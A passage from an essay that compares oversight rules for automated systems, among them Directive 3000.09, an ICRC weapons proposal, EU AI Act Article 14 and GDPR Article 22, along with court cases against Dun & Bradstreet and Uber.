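| Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon performs in realistic conditions | Set limits and switch functions on or off | Nothing |
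| ICRC proposal | The weapon's likely effects | Supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time | Nothing, though it would ban weapons that target people |

Article 14 would let the bank's reviewer work without knowing why the model refused a particular applicant, but he may be entitled to learn how the bank used his data. If he is, someone at the bank has to find out. The bank would then have little reason to keep the explanation from the reviewer, who could use it before the letter goes out.

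Good outcomes alone don't satisfy any of these rules for the decisions they cover. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to accepting them because it relies heavily on testing, but it still calls for commanders to exercise judgement. Outcomes matter more for the systems that the rules leave out. Article 14 doesn't require the bank to have anyone oversee its fraud detector, and Article 22 doesn't apply to automated decisions with minor effects. Customers can still complain about bad results, and other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

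Few court rulings address these questions. Dun & Bradstreet lost because it had told a customer too little, and Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers did much. Neither case required the judges to decide how many of a system's mistakes a competent reviewer should catch.
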